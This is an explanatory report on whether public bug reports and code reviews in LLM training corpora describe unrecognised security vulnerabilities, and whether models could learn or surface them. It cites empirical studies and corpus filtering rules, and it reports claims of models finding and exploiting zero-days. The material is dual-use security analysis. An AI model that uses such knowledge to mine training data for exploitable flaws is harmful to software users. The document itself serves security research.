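# How public bug discussions in training data could help language models find security vulnerabilities

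## What does it mean for a vulnerability to be public but unrecognised?

Nearly every large program contains faults, and the people who write and use open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, discuss those faults in public. A user describes a crash, a developer works out the cause, and someone else reviews the repair. Occasionally the fault would also let an attacker break into a computer, and nobody in the discussion notices. Companies train large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants) on enormous amounts of public text and code, which can include these discussions. A model may therefore have learned from a description of a security flaw that no security specialist ever read. As models have become good at security work, it has started to matter in practice whether this makes such flaws easier to find, and who benefits if it does.

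A *bug* is a fault that makes software behave in a way its authors did not intend. Most bugs are only a nuisance. A *vulnerability* is a bug, or a mistake in a program's design, that someone could use to break a system's security, for instance to read private files or take over the machine. An *exploit* is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something forbidden. A *proof of concept* is an input that only shows that someone can trigger the vulnerability, often by causing a crash. People can know about a bug for years without realising that it is a vulnerability, and even those who realise it may not be able to write an exploit.

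### A crash report and what became of it

Suppose a user opens a picture in Fernleaf, an imaginary photo-album program, and the program crashes. She files a report in the project's *issue tracker*, the site where users and developers report and discuss its bugs. She writes that only one picture causes the crash and that its caption is several pages long. A second user sees the same problem. Two days later, a developer answers that Fernleaf sets aside a fixed amount of memory for captions and that this one does not fit.

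He writes a fix that cuts long captions short and publishes it as a *pull request*, a proposed code change that other developers review in public. The reviewer asks only whether the shortened caption should end in three dots. On 12 March the change enters the code as a *commit*, a recorded change with a short message explaining it, in this case "Fix crash on very long captions". The next release, in April, includes the fix. Nobody in the thread has mentioned security, and they all treat the crash as an ordinary bug caused by long text.

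In October a security researcher, reading Fernleaf's old code for another reason, realises that the surplus text from the long caption spilled into neighbouring memory, and that a caption written for the purpose could have made the program run the sender's instructions. The researcher tells the maintainers privately, and in November they publish a *CVE*, an entry in the public catalogue (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) that gives each recognised vulnerability a number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations, often the software's own makers, assign these numbers when they have reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, and a fault without any security impact should not count as one. Someone therefore has to judge whether a fault is a vulnerability, and from March to October nobody had done so for this one, so the catalogue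 held nothing on Fernleaf.

People can discuss a vulnerability in public for days or months before it receives a CVE entry. *Early Detection of Security-Relevant Bug Reports using Machine Learning* (Sawadogo, Guimard and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2005 report to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, about a crash at every start. An early comment contained the words "buffer overflow", which a specialist would recognise as a warning sign. Four days in, the seventh comment passed on news reports of an exploit, but its writer still insisted that this was not a security issue. The CVE followed a day later. *Automating the Detection of Code Vulnerabilities by Analyzing GitHub Issues* (Cipollone, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites CVE-2023-48305, a vulnerability first discussed on GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source projects, nearly six months before its CVE entry was created.

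### Four states of knowledge

Fernleaf's flaw passed through four states, which differ in who knew what and in what a reader could have found in public.

| State | In the Fernleaf story | What is in public |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown to everyone | Before 3 March | The faulty code and nothing about it |
| Written down but not recognised | March to October | The symptom, the cause and the fix, without a word about security |
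| Known privately | October to November | The same text, while a few people know what it implies |
| Publicly catalogued | From November | A CVE entry describing the vulnerability |

Flaws do not always go through these stages in order, and many skip one. If a researcher finds a vulnerability by reading code, without a crash report, it goes straight from unknown to privately known.

*Security impact ratings considered harmful* (Arnold, Abbott and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "hidden impact" for bugs whose security consequences are recognised only after developers have disclosed them. It compared the date of the public fix with the date of the CVE for all 218 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, that entered the CVE list from 2006 to 2008. The fix came more than two weeks before the CVE for 56 of them, about a quarter, and more than eight weeks before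 for 31. These counts are a lower bound, because the method can only catch bugs that somebody eventually recognised as vulnerabilities. The kernel's developers write on the Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* page that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable, but that this is often not evident when they fix it, and that they expect to miss some fixes that should get a CVE number.

When a vulnerability is known only privately, people are usually keeping it that way on purpose. In *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports a vulnerability to the maintainers in confidence, and the parties publish it only after a fix exists or an agreed deadline passes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has long acted as a go-between in such cases, describes the process as repeatedly asking who else should be told, until the answer is no one. It says the purpose is to reduce the adversary's advantage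 while people are still dealing with the flaw.

Attackers can recognise that a public bug is a vulnerability before its maintainers do. In November 2003, intruders broke into servers of the Debian project, which produces a widely used version of Linux. Arnold and colleagues recount that the intruders used a kernel bug for which a fix had been public for eight weeks. Few people had installed the fix, because no one had classified the bug as a security matter. Debian's team discovered that it was one by analysing the program the intruders had left behind.

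Open-source projects find it hard to keep vulnerabilities secret because they fix their code in public. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) describes how Firefox, Chromium, Apache, the Linux kernel and OpenSSL all put fixes for vulnerabilities in public repositories (a project's store of code and its history) before announcing what the fixes were for. When a commit message does not mention security, an outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether the maintainer was unaware of the vulnerability or chose not to mention it. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation in Maven* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined 832 CVEs in Java libraries and found that in 43.4% of cases, no public information linked the fix to a vulnerability. That figure includes both vulnerabilities that maintainers kept quiet about and ones they did not recognise, so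 it is not the share that nobody had recognised.

The same doubt applies to individual cases. Sawadogo and colleagues give a second example, an Apache thread from August 2014 in which someone asks for some settings to become configurable. Nobody mentions security until the following February, when a developer adds that the change fixed CVE-2014-3579. Because the CVE number contains 2014, somebody may have reserved it that year, in which case the omission was probably deliberate.

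Even a catalogued vulnerability stays useful to attackers for a while. An *N-day* is a publicly disclosed vulnerability with a fix that some systems have not yet installed, and the *patch gap* is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given system. In November, a Fernleaf user who still runs the February version has had a patch gap of seven months so far. Such delays are common. Hasan and colleagues traced 1,677 cases in which a project that depended on a vulnerable library moved to the repaired version. In 85.3% of them, the project moved after the vulnerability had appeared in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which builds on the CVE list. Half of those moves came more than 88 days after the vulnerability appeared there.

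### What "zero-day" leaves open

A *zero-day* is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers. Researchers at the policy institute RAND explain that the name refers to the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw. The term describes only what the maintainers know, so a vulnerability can be a zero-day even if an issue tracker already contains a description of the fault.

The term "zero-day" is often used more loosely than this. CERT/CC's *Improving Definitions of Common Terms* lists three definitions of a zero-day vulnerability. The first, which follows US government policy, covers a vulnerability that neither the vendor nor the public knows about. Another covers one that becomes public before the vendor knows about it, and the third covers one that becomes public before a fix is available. Fernleaf's flaw fits none of these neatly. In June the maintainers knew about the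 bug and had fixed it, but they didn't know it was a vulnerability. It was a zero-day in the sense that they were unaware of the security problem, but it would not be one for RAND's researchers, who reserve the term for vulnerabilities without a public fix.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, define zero-days as bugs that were not previously known to exist. They argue that when a language model finds one, the discovery must be genuine because the bug cannot have appeared in the training text. This is true of a flaw that nobody knew about. But if a user once described the flaw as a crash, that description could have been in the training text even if the vulnerability surprised the maintainers. Their surprise is therefore not enough, and someone would have to check that no such description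 existed. That is harder than looking for a CVE, for the same reasons that kept people from exploiting this text.

### Why the text was hard to use

The first obstacle to recognising vulnerabilities was the number of reports. An active project accumulates far more than anyone can read with security in mind, and few of them matter. According to the Linux kernel documentation, even the private channel for urgent security problems receives mostly regular bugs. The kernel's maintainers also want most bugs handled in public, because a wider audience produces better fixes. This good practice will keep producing ordinary-looking discussion.

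The material is also scattered. Hasan and colleagues examined the 471 Java fixes that had public information about the vulnerability. They found it in separate issue trackers in 192 cases, in GitHub pull requests in 116, in GitHub issues in 71, and in commits, advisories and other places in the rest. A person following only one of these sources would have missed most of the information.

Projects tag reports that they take to be about security, so a vulnerability that nobody recognises goes untagged. In samples of 800 reports each from Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, Sawadogo and colleagues found that reports with a security tag closed after a median of 49.5 days, compared with 2,248 days for the others. Closing a report is only a rough sign that someone fixed the bug. The missing tag helps hide the vulnerability from attackers, who have no label to search for, but it also tends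 to leave the flaw unfixed for longer because maintainers don't prioritise it.

The need for expertise is probably the most fundamental of these obstacles, because even a careful specialist can draw the wrong conclusion from a report. In February 2001 the developers of sudo, a program that lets chosen users run commands with extra privileges, fixed a memory bug. Its only unauthorised change to memory was to overwrite a single byte and immediately restore it. Arnold and colleagues write that the security expert Florian Weimer analysed the bug in detail and called an exploit "highly unlikely". By November an exploit that gave full control of the machine was public.

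The same paper also contains evidence on the other side. The researchers spent a few hours reading bug fixes for one version of the kernel and found a bug with serious security consequences that had been public for more than ten months without a CVE. They wrote an exploit in a few more hours, then reported the problem. They say this took no extensive expertise. That may be true by the standards of a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose lead author had also built a system for repairing running kernels. The episode shows that people with the right background could recognise and exploit such a bug within hours, but few people had that background.

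### Two strengths of one claim

A language model might lower each of these barriers, since it can take in large amounts of text from many places and connect a plain description with its technical meaning. Developers may include this text in the *training corpus*, the text and code from which the model learns, or the model may look it up while it works, as a person would look up a web page. The corpus contains little or nothing written after a date called the *knowledge cutoff*. A model with a June cutoff could have learned from the Fernleaf thread, but not from the CVE.

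That window is real. Cipollone and colleagues wanted to test a model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on GitHub issues that it could not have seen, so they discarded everything older than its cutoff of September 2021. To be safe they also discarded a further 3% of their collection: issues that people had written before the cutoff and that turned out to be vulnerabilities after it. (They had chosen projects with many known vulnerabilities, so the 3% is no guide to how common such threads are in general.)

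The weak form of the claim is that public text about bugs helps models find flaws. A model that has learned from thousands of crash reports and their fixes might notice an unchecked caption length in another program that nobody has discussed. A model that finds a flaw by reading a thread while answering would count too. The strong form is that models reveal specific flaws retained from threads in their training data. For example, someone asks in July about Fernleaf's February version, and a model without internet access points to the captions because it retained what the user and the developer wrote in March.

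The weak form could easily be true while the strong form is false, and the two need different evidence. It would be surprising if so much worked material on faults and repairs taught a model nothing about faults, so the main question about the weak form is how much the material helps. The strong form is more alarming because anyone who knew how to prompt the model could extract leads from old threads. It is also harder to prove, since one has to show that a description existed before the training cutoff, that the model retained it, and that the model did not simply work the flaw out from the code.

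Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. Their training corpus contained 159 gigabytes of Python code, collected in May 2020 from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. Codex was worse at finding vulnerabilities than even rudimentary static-analysis tools, which check source code against fixed rules without running it. It did not give better or more efficient results than these tools in any test. The researchers also judged that Codex did not materially lower the barrier to writing malicious software.

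Chen and colleagues did not expect this to last. They predicted that sufficiently capable models would excel at finding flaws that depend on what a program is for, such as letting the wrong person approve a payment. Rule-based tools catch simple errors but tend to miss these flaws. Chen and colleagues also came close to the strong form when they noted that models can reproduce patterns from their training data, so any sensitive data in public repositories should count as already compromised. They had in mind material such as passwords left in code. An unrecognised vulnerability is harder to extract than a password because someone must still see what it means. By April 2026, Carlini and colleagues had reported that Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser.

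## How many vulnerabilities sit in public bug reports and code reviews?

Nobody has a full count of the unrecognised vulnerabilities in public text, because someone has to recognise a vulnerability before counting it. Researchers have tried to estimate the number in two ways. Some ask an expert to reread suspicious-looking threads in a project's issue tracker. Others work out how many entries in the CVE list were first treated as ordinary bugs.

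### An expert rereads one tracker

Simion, van der Horst and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *Beyond CVEs*. They wanted to know how many *untracked vulnerabilities* open-source projects have, meaning vulnerabilities that someone has described in public but that have no CVE entry. They chose four large projects written in C++. C++ programmers manage memory themselves, so their programs are prone to mistakes like Fernleaf's.

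The four trackers held 41,181 issues, GitHub's term for the reports in its trackers. That is far too many for an expert to read, so the researchers first ran them through a *classifier*, a program that sorts text into categories. The classifier was a small language model they had trained on old bug reports from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Labels on those reports show which ones concerned security. The classifier marked each issue as security-related or not, based only on the opening post. "Security-related" is broader than "vulnerability" and includes, for example, requests for stronger encryption.

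| Project | What it is | Issues | Flagged as security-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClickHouse | Database | 16,013 | 127 | 0.79% |
| OpenCV | Image-analysis library | 7,978 | 106 | 1.33% |
| Bitcoin | Software that runs the currency | 7,284 | 175 | 2.40% |
| gRPC | Library that lets programs on different machines call each other | 9,906 | 232 | 2.34% |
| All four | | 41,181 | 640 | 1.55% |

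The team then recruited a security expert to check the flagged issues by hand. The expert is an administrator at one of the organisations that assign CVE numbers, and so regularly decides which problems qualify for one. The expert only had time to review gRPC's 232 flagged issues, reading the whole discussion and the related pull requests for each. The expert judged that 52 of them (22.4%) could qualify for a CVE, which is about one in every 190 issues in the tracker. The National Vulnerability Database listed only 11 vulnerabilities for gRPC at the time, and none of the 52 was among them.

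gRPC's maintainers have a label for issues that touch on security, but only 3 of the 52 carried it. For the other 49, the maintainers may have missed the security side of the problem, or they may have seen it and not bothered with the label.

The fivefold count overstates the danger, because the vulnerabilities the expert scored were generally less severe than those already in the database. On the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard severity scale from 0 to 10, they averaged 5.3, and the most common score was 5.1, which came up 44 times. *Beyond CVEs* (Simion, 2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, gives an example of a 5.1 in which an attacker with local access to the machine could, under the right conditions, stop the program from working but could not read or change any data. Simion and colleagues suspect that people tend to report severe flaws somewhere less public,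 which leaves the milder ones in the tracker. If they are right, a model that learned from trackers would mostly learn about moderate flaws.

The thesis contains the same 9,906 gRPC issues, 232 flags and 52 confirmations, so it is an earlier account of the same experiment. Nobody has yet repeated the expert's review on another project. The thesis adds that the issues were closed, but maintainers had not necessarily fixed them, since they also close duplicates and reports that nobody follows up. Sawadogo and colleagues point out that an attacker could offer a patch that fixes the symptom a user complained about but keeps the vulnerability hidden for later use. Simion describes the vulnerabilities in public trackers as "usually unpatched", but the gRPC figures do not separate fixed cases from unfixed ones, so it is unknown how many of the 52 still worked when the expert read about them.

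### What 10,000 issues might hold

For a sense of scale, imagine a project with 10,000 issues and apply the two Delft rates to it:

- 10,000 issues × 1.55% = 155 issues flagged as security-related
- 155 flagged issues × 22% ≈ 34 that could qualify for a CVE

This estimate is rough because the flagging rate comes from four projects, while the share of flags that were real vulnerabilities comes from gRPC alone. With gRPC's rates for both, 10,000 issues would give 234 flags and about 52 vulnerabilities, about 50% more than this estimate. The expert read none of the 408 flagged issues from the other three projects. If 10% of those were real vulnerabilities, the four projects together would have about 23 per 10,000 issues, and if 40% were, they would have about 52.

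Missed cases would raise the number. In a test on Chromium reports that were new to it, the classifier caught 94 of 100 security-related ones. If it did as well everywhere, the 34 would become 36. But it probably does worse on unfamiliar projects. It failed to flag three gRPC issues that CVE entries cite, because their opening posts were very short or consisted mainly of links. It would also miss any thread in which the revealing detail comes after the opening post, as in the Firefox discussion. If it caught only half of the cases, the 34 would become 68. The expert did not look at the 9,674 gRPC issues that the classifier did not flag, so there is no way to tell whether 36 or 68 is closer.

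The count of 52 could also be too high. Only one person judged what could plausibly qualify for a CVE, and a second expert might have rejected some of the 52.

Simion and colleagues note that developers started about 1.7 million new C++ projects on GitHub in the year to August 2025, and write that the number of untracked vulnerabilities would be substantial if the same proportion held there. That assumption seems weak, because the four projects are large, old enough to have long issue trackers, and known to have had vulnerabilities before, while most new projects have hardly any issues filed.

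The share of bug reports that concern security varies a lot, even among established projects. *Security Bug Report Prediction Within and Across Projects* (Soltaniani, Ghafari and Sayagh, 2025) uses five collections of bug reports labelled by other researchers. Security reports made up 1.92% of the 41,940 reports from Chromium. In sets of 1,000 reports from each of four other projects, the share ranged from 4.7% for Wicket, a framework for building websites, to 17.9% for Derby, a database. A figure of 34 per 10,000 is best taken as an order of magnitude, meaning probably dozens in a tracker of that size and probably not thousands.

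### Why a good score still means many false alarms

Anyone looking for these threads, whether to fix the flaws or exploit them, has to sort through the rest. Researchers usually measure how well a classifier does this by its *precision*, the share of flagged issues that are security-related, and its *recall*, the share of all security-related issues that it flags.

In December 2025, *SEBERTIS* (Masoumzadeh, Li and colleagues) reported a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.69 for a new classifier on 1,000 GitHub issues that had not been used to develop it. Both figures were above 0.98 on the development collection. The researchers chose the 1,000 issues so that half were security-related. The proportion in a real tracker is usually far lower, so the classifier's precision there would probably be lower too.

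In a tracker with 10,000 issues, of which 200 are security-related (close to Chromium's 1.92%), the classifier's recall of 0.69 means it would find 137 of the 200 and miss 63. Its precision of 0.71 in the original test implies about 139 false alarms among the test's 500 ordinary issues, or 28%. At that rate, the 9,800 ordinary issues in the larger tracker would produce about 2,700 false alarms. With the same classifier, only about one in 21 flagged issues would then be security-related.

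The exact ratio depends on how the researchers calculated their scores. They also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and should lie between them. Theirs is 0.676, slightly below both, so all three scores are probably averages over the security-related issues and the ordinary ones. In that case, instead of 5%, about 7% of the alarms in the imaginary tracker would be correct if the classifier flags few issues, or 3.5% if it flags many. In every case, more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

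The classifier's correct alarms may not be very useful either. Masoumzadeh and colleagues counted an issue as security-related if it had a tag such as "security" or "vulnerability". They tried to stop the classifier from relying on telltale words, but it still learned from issues that somebody had already recognised. They note that such tags are often missing. Most of the issues the gRPC expert found had no such tag, so a classifier could predict tags perfectly and still miss nearly all of them.

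Tests against the CVE list have a similar problem. Cipollone and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo which issues described a vulnerability. It flagged 85% of the issues that had a CVE, but only a third of all its flags were correct by that standard. When the researchers checked some of the supposed mistakes, they found reports of buffer overflows and crashes that counted as errors because no CVE referred to them. Some may well have been harmless, but others could have been untracked vulnerabilities of the kind the Delft team was looking for, in which case the test wrongly penalized the model for flagging them. The best system that Cipollone and colleagues built reached a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.55, and its precision may be understated for the same reason.

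Newer general-purpose models do better. On the 1,000 issues from the SEBERTIS test, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both reached a precision of about 0.85 and a recall above 0.8, though some of those issues may have been in their training data. Both models are old, and current ones are presumably better still.

The Delft result also shows that a modest classifier can be useful to someone who knows how to use its output. The researchers set theirs to flag an issue only at very high confidence, which left the expert with 232 threads to read instead of 9,906. The expert read between four and five threads for every vulnerability confirmed. A maintainer or an attacker with the same expertise could manage that much reading.

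### Vulnerabilities that began as ordinary bugs

Starting from the CVE list avoids most of these difficulties because someone has already confirmed that each vulnerability is real, but this method can only give a lower bound.

GitHub is the obvious place to look for the earlier discussions. Cipollone and colleagues collected 113,735 entries that the National Vulnerability Database published between January 2019 and June 2024. These entries linked to GitHub 42,165 times, four times as often as to the next most common site. The researchers then gathered 4,379 issues from the 31 GitHub repositories with the most vulnerabilities in the preceding year. Of these issues, 844 (19%) had a link to a CVE, but that share depends on how the researchers chose the projects and the issues without a CVE link.

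A link from a CVE to an issue also does not show which came first. The gap of nearly six months before CVE-2023-48305 is only one example. Cipollone and colleagues also cite an earlier study of about 709,000 tweets from 2016 to 2018, which found that nearly a quarter of vulnerabilities were mentioned on Twitter before their official disclosure. Those tweets contained CVE numbers, however, so these were vulnerabilities that somebody had already recognised, rather than bugs that everyone took for a nuisance.

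The best figures for that are still the ones Arnold and colleagues collected from the Linux kernel. They also found that, on any given day in 2006, there were between 4 and 11 bugs that the kernel's developers had fixed in public but that were only later recognised as vulnerabilities. In 2007 there were between 6 and 16. An attacker who could identify them would always have had at least four to choose from in those two years.

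Arnold and colleagues counted each delay from the date the bug was fixed, but many users' machines still had the bugs after that date. Of the 30 bugs with the longest delays, 24 were in Red Hat's own versions of the kernel, and the company fixed none of the 24 until after someone discovered the security consequences. A thread that ends with a fix can therefore describe a vulnerability that is still open for most of the people who run the software.

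Later researchers called such vulnerabilities *hidden impact bugs*, among them Wijayasekara (2014) in *Identifying Software Vulnerabilities Through Textual Information in Bug Databases*. In *Mining Bug Databases for Unidentified Software Vulnerabilities*, Wijayasekara, Manic and colleagues (2012) examined the bug databases of the Linux kernel and MySQL, a widely used database program, and concluded that hidden impact bugs made up a significant portion of the vulnerabilities in both.

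*Estimating Software Vulnerabilities* (Wright, Larsen and McQueen, 2013) examined how many bugs in MySQL's server were misclassified vulnerabilities. This line of research produced estimates far above the number of vulnerabilities then known. The Delft result, from a different project more than a decade later, agrees with this, though both rest on extrapolation or on one expert's judgement. The older shares describe past practice, since projects now handle security reports differently, but they show that the problem is much older than language models.

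### What reviewers noticed before the code went in

Bug reports usually describe what went wrong for a user. Code reviews come earlier and are more precise, because reviewers comment on particular lines and sometimes explain exactly how the code could fail. If the project adopts the change anyway, the explanation stays public next to the faulty code.

Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, studied reviews in two projects with a long history of vulnerabilities, the programming language PHP and OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the traffic on the internet. They looked for *coding weaknesses*, meaning faults that can lead to a vulnerability, such as failing to check user input. They used software to pick out the most promising of 135,560 review comments, read 6,146 by hand, and found 188 security concerns in OpenSSL and 123 in PHP.

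Reviewers raised most of these concerns without using attack terminology. In an initial sample of 400 comments from each project, they raised coding weaknesses 21 to 33.5 times as often as outright vulnerabilities.

Public reviews also contained relatively few concerns about the kinds of mistakes that have caused the most known vulnerabilities. Memory buffer errors accounted for 21% of known vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and 29% in PHP. Poor resource management accounted for another 21% and 17%, respectively. Each category made up less than a tenth of the concerns reviewers raised.

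Charoenwet and colleagues then followed each concern to see what became of it, leaving out two PHP cases that they could not trace.

| What happened to the concern | OpenSSL | PHP |
|---|---|---|
| The developer fixed it and the project accepted the change | 70 | 45 |
| The developer tried to fix it, but the change never went in | 8 | 3 |
| Both sides agreed to fix it in a separate change | 20 | 22 |
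| The discussion ended without agreement on what to do | 36 | 22 |
| They dismissed it as mistaken or as an acceptable design choice | 49 | 18 |
| Nobody responded | 5 | 11 |
| Total | 188 | 121 |

Nearly one in five concerns ended without agreement in both projects. Not all of these became flaws in the software, because the projects never adopted many of the disputed changes. Of the 58 concerns, 23 (16 in OpenSSL and 7 in PHP) were about changes that the project adopted with no sign that anyone had dealt with the problem. That is 6% to 9% of all the concerns. In one of these cases, the developer and the other reviewers agreed that the concern was valid but disagreed about the solution, and the project adopted the change as it was.

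Developers promised to fix 42 of the concerns elsewhere. The projects adopted the changes that raised 23 of these in the meantime, and the researchers could not confirm that all the promised fixes followed. They also did not establish whether any of the remaining weaknesses was exploitable. In the 23 cases without agreement, a vulnerability could have entered the code with a public warning attached, though some of these cases may be harmless.

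*Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that a higher share of security issues went unresolved in four other projects. Two belong to OpenStack, which runs cloud computing services, and two to Qt, a toolkit for building graphical programs. The researchers used a keyword search to narrow 432,585 review comments from January 2017 to June 2022 down to 20,995, then read those by hand and found 614 about security, or about one in 700 of the original comments. Reviewers, rather than developers, raised 539 of the 614. Developers resolved 355 of the 539 (65.9%) and left 161 unresolved (29.9%). In the remaining 23 cases, the developer promised a later fix, but the researchers could not find out whether it was made.

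Yu and colleagues counted a problem as resolved if the developer abandoned the whole change, so their 161 cases are more likely to have ended up in the software than the disagreements in OpenSSL and PHP. But they defined security defects broadly. Well over half of the 539 were crashes or race conditions (where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first), and many of those would never be given a CVE. Their keyword search also favoured comments containing words associated with security or with a known type of fault, so it would have missed the review of Fernleaf's fix, with its question about three dots.

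Developers resolved 81.3% of the defects when reviewers proposed a specific solution, compared with 59.5% when reviewers only pointed the defect out. For 97 of the 161 unresolved defects, the discussion shows why the developer left them alone. In 44 cases, someone thought the defect was not worth fixing at that point, often because the fix would take too much work or the problem seemed unlikely to arise in normal use, though attackers are not limited to normal use. Developers and reviewers disagreed in another 33 cases, and in 11 nobody had a clear solution. For the other 64 defects, neither the developer nor the reviewer gave a reason.

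## Which of these discussions end up in training data?

A model can learn from a bug discussion during training only if its developer put it in the training corpus. The companies behind the leading models keep their corpora secret, but some research groups have published theirs, along with the rules they used to choose the text. Their papers confirm that developers train models on issue threads and code reviews from GitHub, and give enough detail to work out what would happen to a thread like Fernleaf's.

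Earlier training datasets mostly left such threads out. The volunteer research group EleutherAI put together the Pile in 2020 from 22 sources, and developers used it to train several early open models, including GPT-J. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) describes its GitHub portion as 95 GiB of code files (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte). Discussions about software came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange (32 GiB), chat logs about Ubuntu, a version of Linux (5.5 GiB), and the technology forum Hacker News (3.9 GiB). The Pile might therefore include a Stack Exchange question about why Fernleaf crashes, but it would include a page from Fernleaf's own issue tracker only if that page happened to be in its sample of ordinary web pages.

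### Issues and code reviews in The Stack v2

In 2024 the BigCode project, led by the companies Hugging Face and ServiceNow, released The Stack v2, a corpus for training its StarCoder2 coding models. The code came from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, and the discussions came from GitHub Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024). GitHub Archive stores each event separately, such as someone opening an issue, commenting on it or closing it, so the team joined the events back into threads.

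The training text for an issue consists of the title and the comments in order, with a marker if someone closed the issue. Numbers replace usernames, so the text shows when the same person wrote two comments but not who that person is. For Fernleaf's thread, it would show that the first participant reported a crash, the second had the same problem, and the third explained that the program sets aside too little memory for captions.

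The record of a pull request is fuller, with the title and description, the affected code before the change, the change itself, general comments and the reviewers' verdicts. Comments on specific code include that code and its line number, and a final marker shows whether the project merged the change. These records are probably the best text in the corpus for learning what a bug looks like, because a single document contains the faulty code, the fix and often the reason for the fix. The main code collection has only the latest archived version of each project, so after a bug is fixed, the old code survives mainly in these records. They include the whole affected file 20% of the time and otherwise only the changed part and some lines around it.

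Issues make up 11.06 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of the corpus, and pull requests make up 19.54 billion. Together they are 3.4% of the 913 billion tokens the team assembled for its largest model. The team trained that model on about four and a half passes through the whole collection.

### What the filters removed

Lozhkov and colleagues first deleted issues with a message under 200 characters and shortened long comments to 100 lines by cutting the middle. This removed 17% of the volume. They then deleted comments by bots, the automated accounts that post test results and reminders, which removed another 3% of the issues.

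The team then used the number of participants as a sign of quality. It kept threads with at least two people, and kept threads by one person only if they had under 7,000 characters of text and no more than ten events. This step removed 38% of the remaining issues. That is surprisingly high, since the researchers put 7,000 characters at the 96th percentile, which suggests that few threads are longer. The paper doesn't break the figure down.

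Suppose nobody had answered the Fernleaf user, and her whole report had been "Fernleaf crashes when I open this picture, but not any other. The caption is several pages long." The filter would have deleted it because it had only 96 characters. If she had pasted in a crash log of several hundred lines, the filter would also have deleted the report, because it would have exceeded 7,000 characters. An unanswered report of two or three paragraphs would have survived, and so would an argument between two developers about whether the crash matters, at almost any length.

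These rules favour bugs that people discussed. Their threads are more likely to contain a diagnosis, like the developer's remark about memory, which would help a model more than a description of the symptom alone. But maintainers are least likely to have acted on reports that nobody answered. If the filters remove many of those, the corpus will contain fewer descriptions of flaws that can still be exploited.

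The team selected pull requests much more strictly, starting with about 300 million and training on 3.3 million, or roughly 1%. It dropped pull requests that were opened by bots, had very short titles or descriptions, or had been neither approved nor adopted by the project. It also sampled from each project to make the collection more varied. If a project had only one eligible pull request, the team kept it with 80% probability. It kept about a tenth of the pull requests from a project with 1,000, and about 100 from each larger project. If OpenSSL had 20,000 eligible pull requests, for example, each would have had a 0.5% chance of inclusion. The most widely used software tends to have the longest review histories, so the corpus contains only a small part of what that software's reviewers wrote.

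As a side effect, the rule about approval discards disputed changes that a project rejected, even though they did no harm. Changes that the project adopted without settling a security concern remain eligible, including the 23 cases that Charoenwet and colleagues found.

None of these filters targeted descriptions of vulnerabilities, though developers could choose to filter them out. The team scanned the code and the discussions for malware, but this removed only 59,442 of 654 million files, and a malware scanner would not flag a comment about long captions.

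### Threads, questions and chat logs in the Common Pile

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes the Common Pile, a newer and broader corpus with eight terabytes of text that is openly licensed or out of copyright. The researchers selected GitHub discussions mainly by licence. They gathered every issue, pull request and comment in GitHub Archive since 2011, about 177 million threads from 19 million repositories, then kept only repositories with permissive licences, which let others reuse the code with few conditions. That left 30.3 million threads from 10 million repositories. It excluded projects under stricter licences, such as the Linux kernel, however informative their discussions were.

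Further filters removed text that was very short, toxic or not in English. There was no rule about the number of participants, so an unanswered crash report that was long enough was more likely to be kept than in The Stack v2. The table gives the amounts left after filtering. The last column is each source's share of the text in the main training mixture for the team's model, Comma.

| Source | What counts as one document | Documents | Size | Share of training text |
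|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | An issue or pull request with its comments | 23.4 million | 40.4 GB | 6.1% |
| Stack Exchange | A question with its answers and all comments | 31.0 million | 89.7 GB | 13.5% |
| Ubuntu chat, from 2004 to March 2025 | One channel's messages for one day | 235,000 | 5.3 GB | 0.8% |

These three sources made up a fifth of the training text, compared with 13% for source code, though much of the Stack Exchange text has nothing to do with software. Their share is large partly because Kandpal and colleagues repeated all three sources six times. They also kept about 74% of the GitHub discussion by size but only 5% of the code, because they wanted well-documented, educational code. A model could therefore be trained many times on a thread about a fault without ever being trained on the program that contained it.

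The Common Pile contains each GitHub comment as its author first posted it, because GitHub Archive's event table does not record edits. If a maintainer edits a comment after realising that it reveals a vulnerability, the original wording is still in the corpus.

If untracked vulnerabilities were only a tenth as common in these threads as the expert found them to be in gRPC's tracker, the 23.4 million threads would describe about 12,000 of them. The true number could be very different, since many threads are pull requests and the average repository has only about three threads, which suggests that most of these projects are tiny. Because the corpus is public, someone could check whether it contains the 52 gRPC issues.

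### Mailing lists and separate bug trackers

Neither The Stack v2 nor the Common Pile has project mailing lists or separate bug trackers among its named sources. The 2005 crash report about Firefox was in Mozilla's own tracker, and the kernel's developers do much of their work by email. Going by the Java fixes that Hasan and colleagues traced, a corpus that takes its threads only from GitHub could include at most about half of these discussions.

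Many archives and trackers are ordinary public web pages, so a general crawl of the web could pick them up. The best-known crawl comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation whose copies of web pages are a standard part of training corpora. But developers use only part of the crawl and filter that part heavily. Biderman and colleagues describe the Pile's sample of Common Crawl as "a tiny fraction" of the whole.

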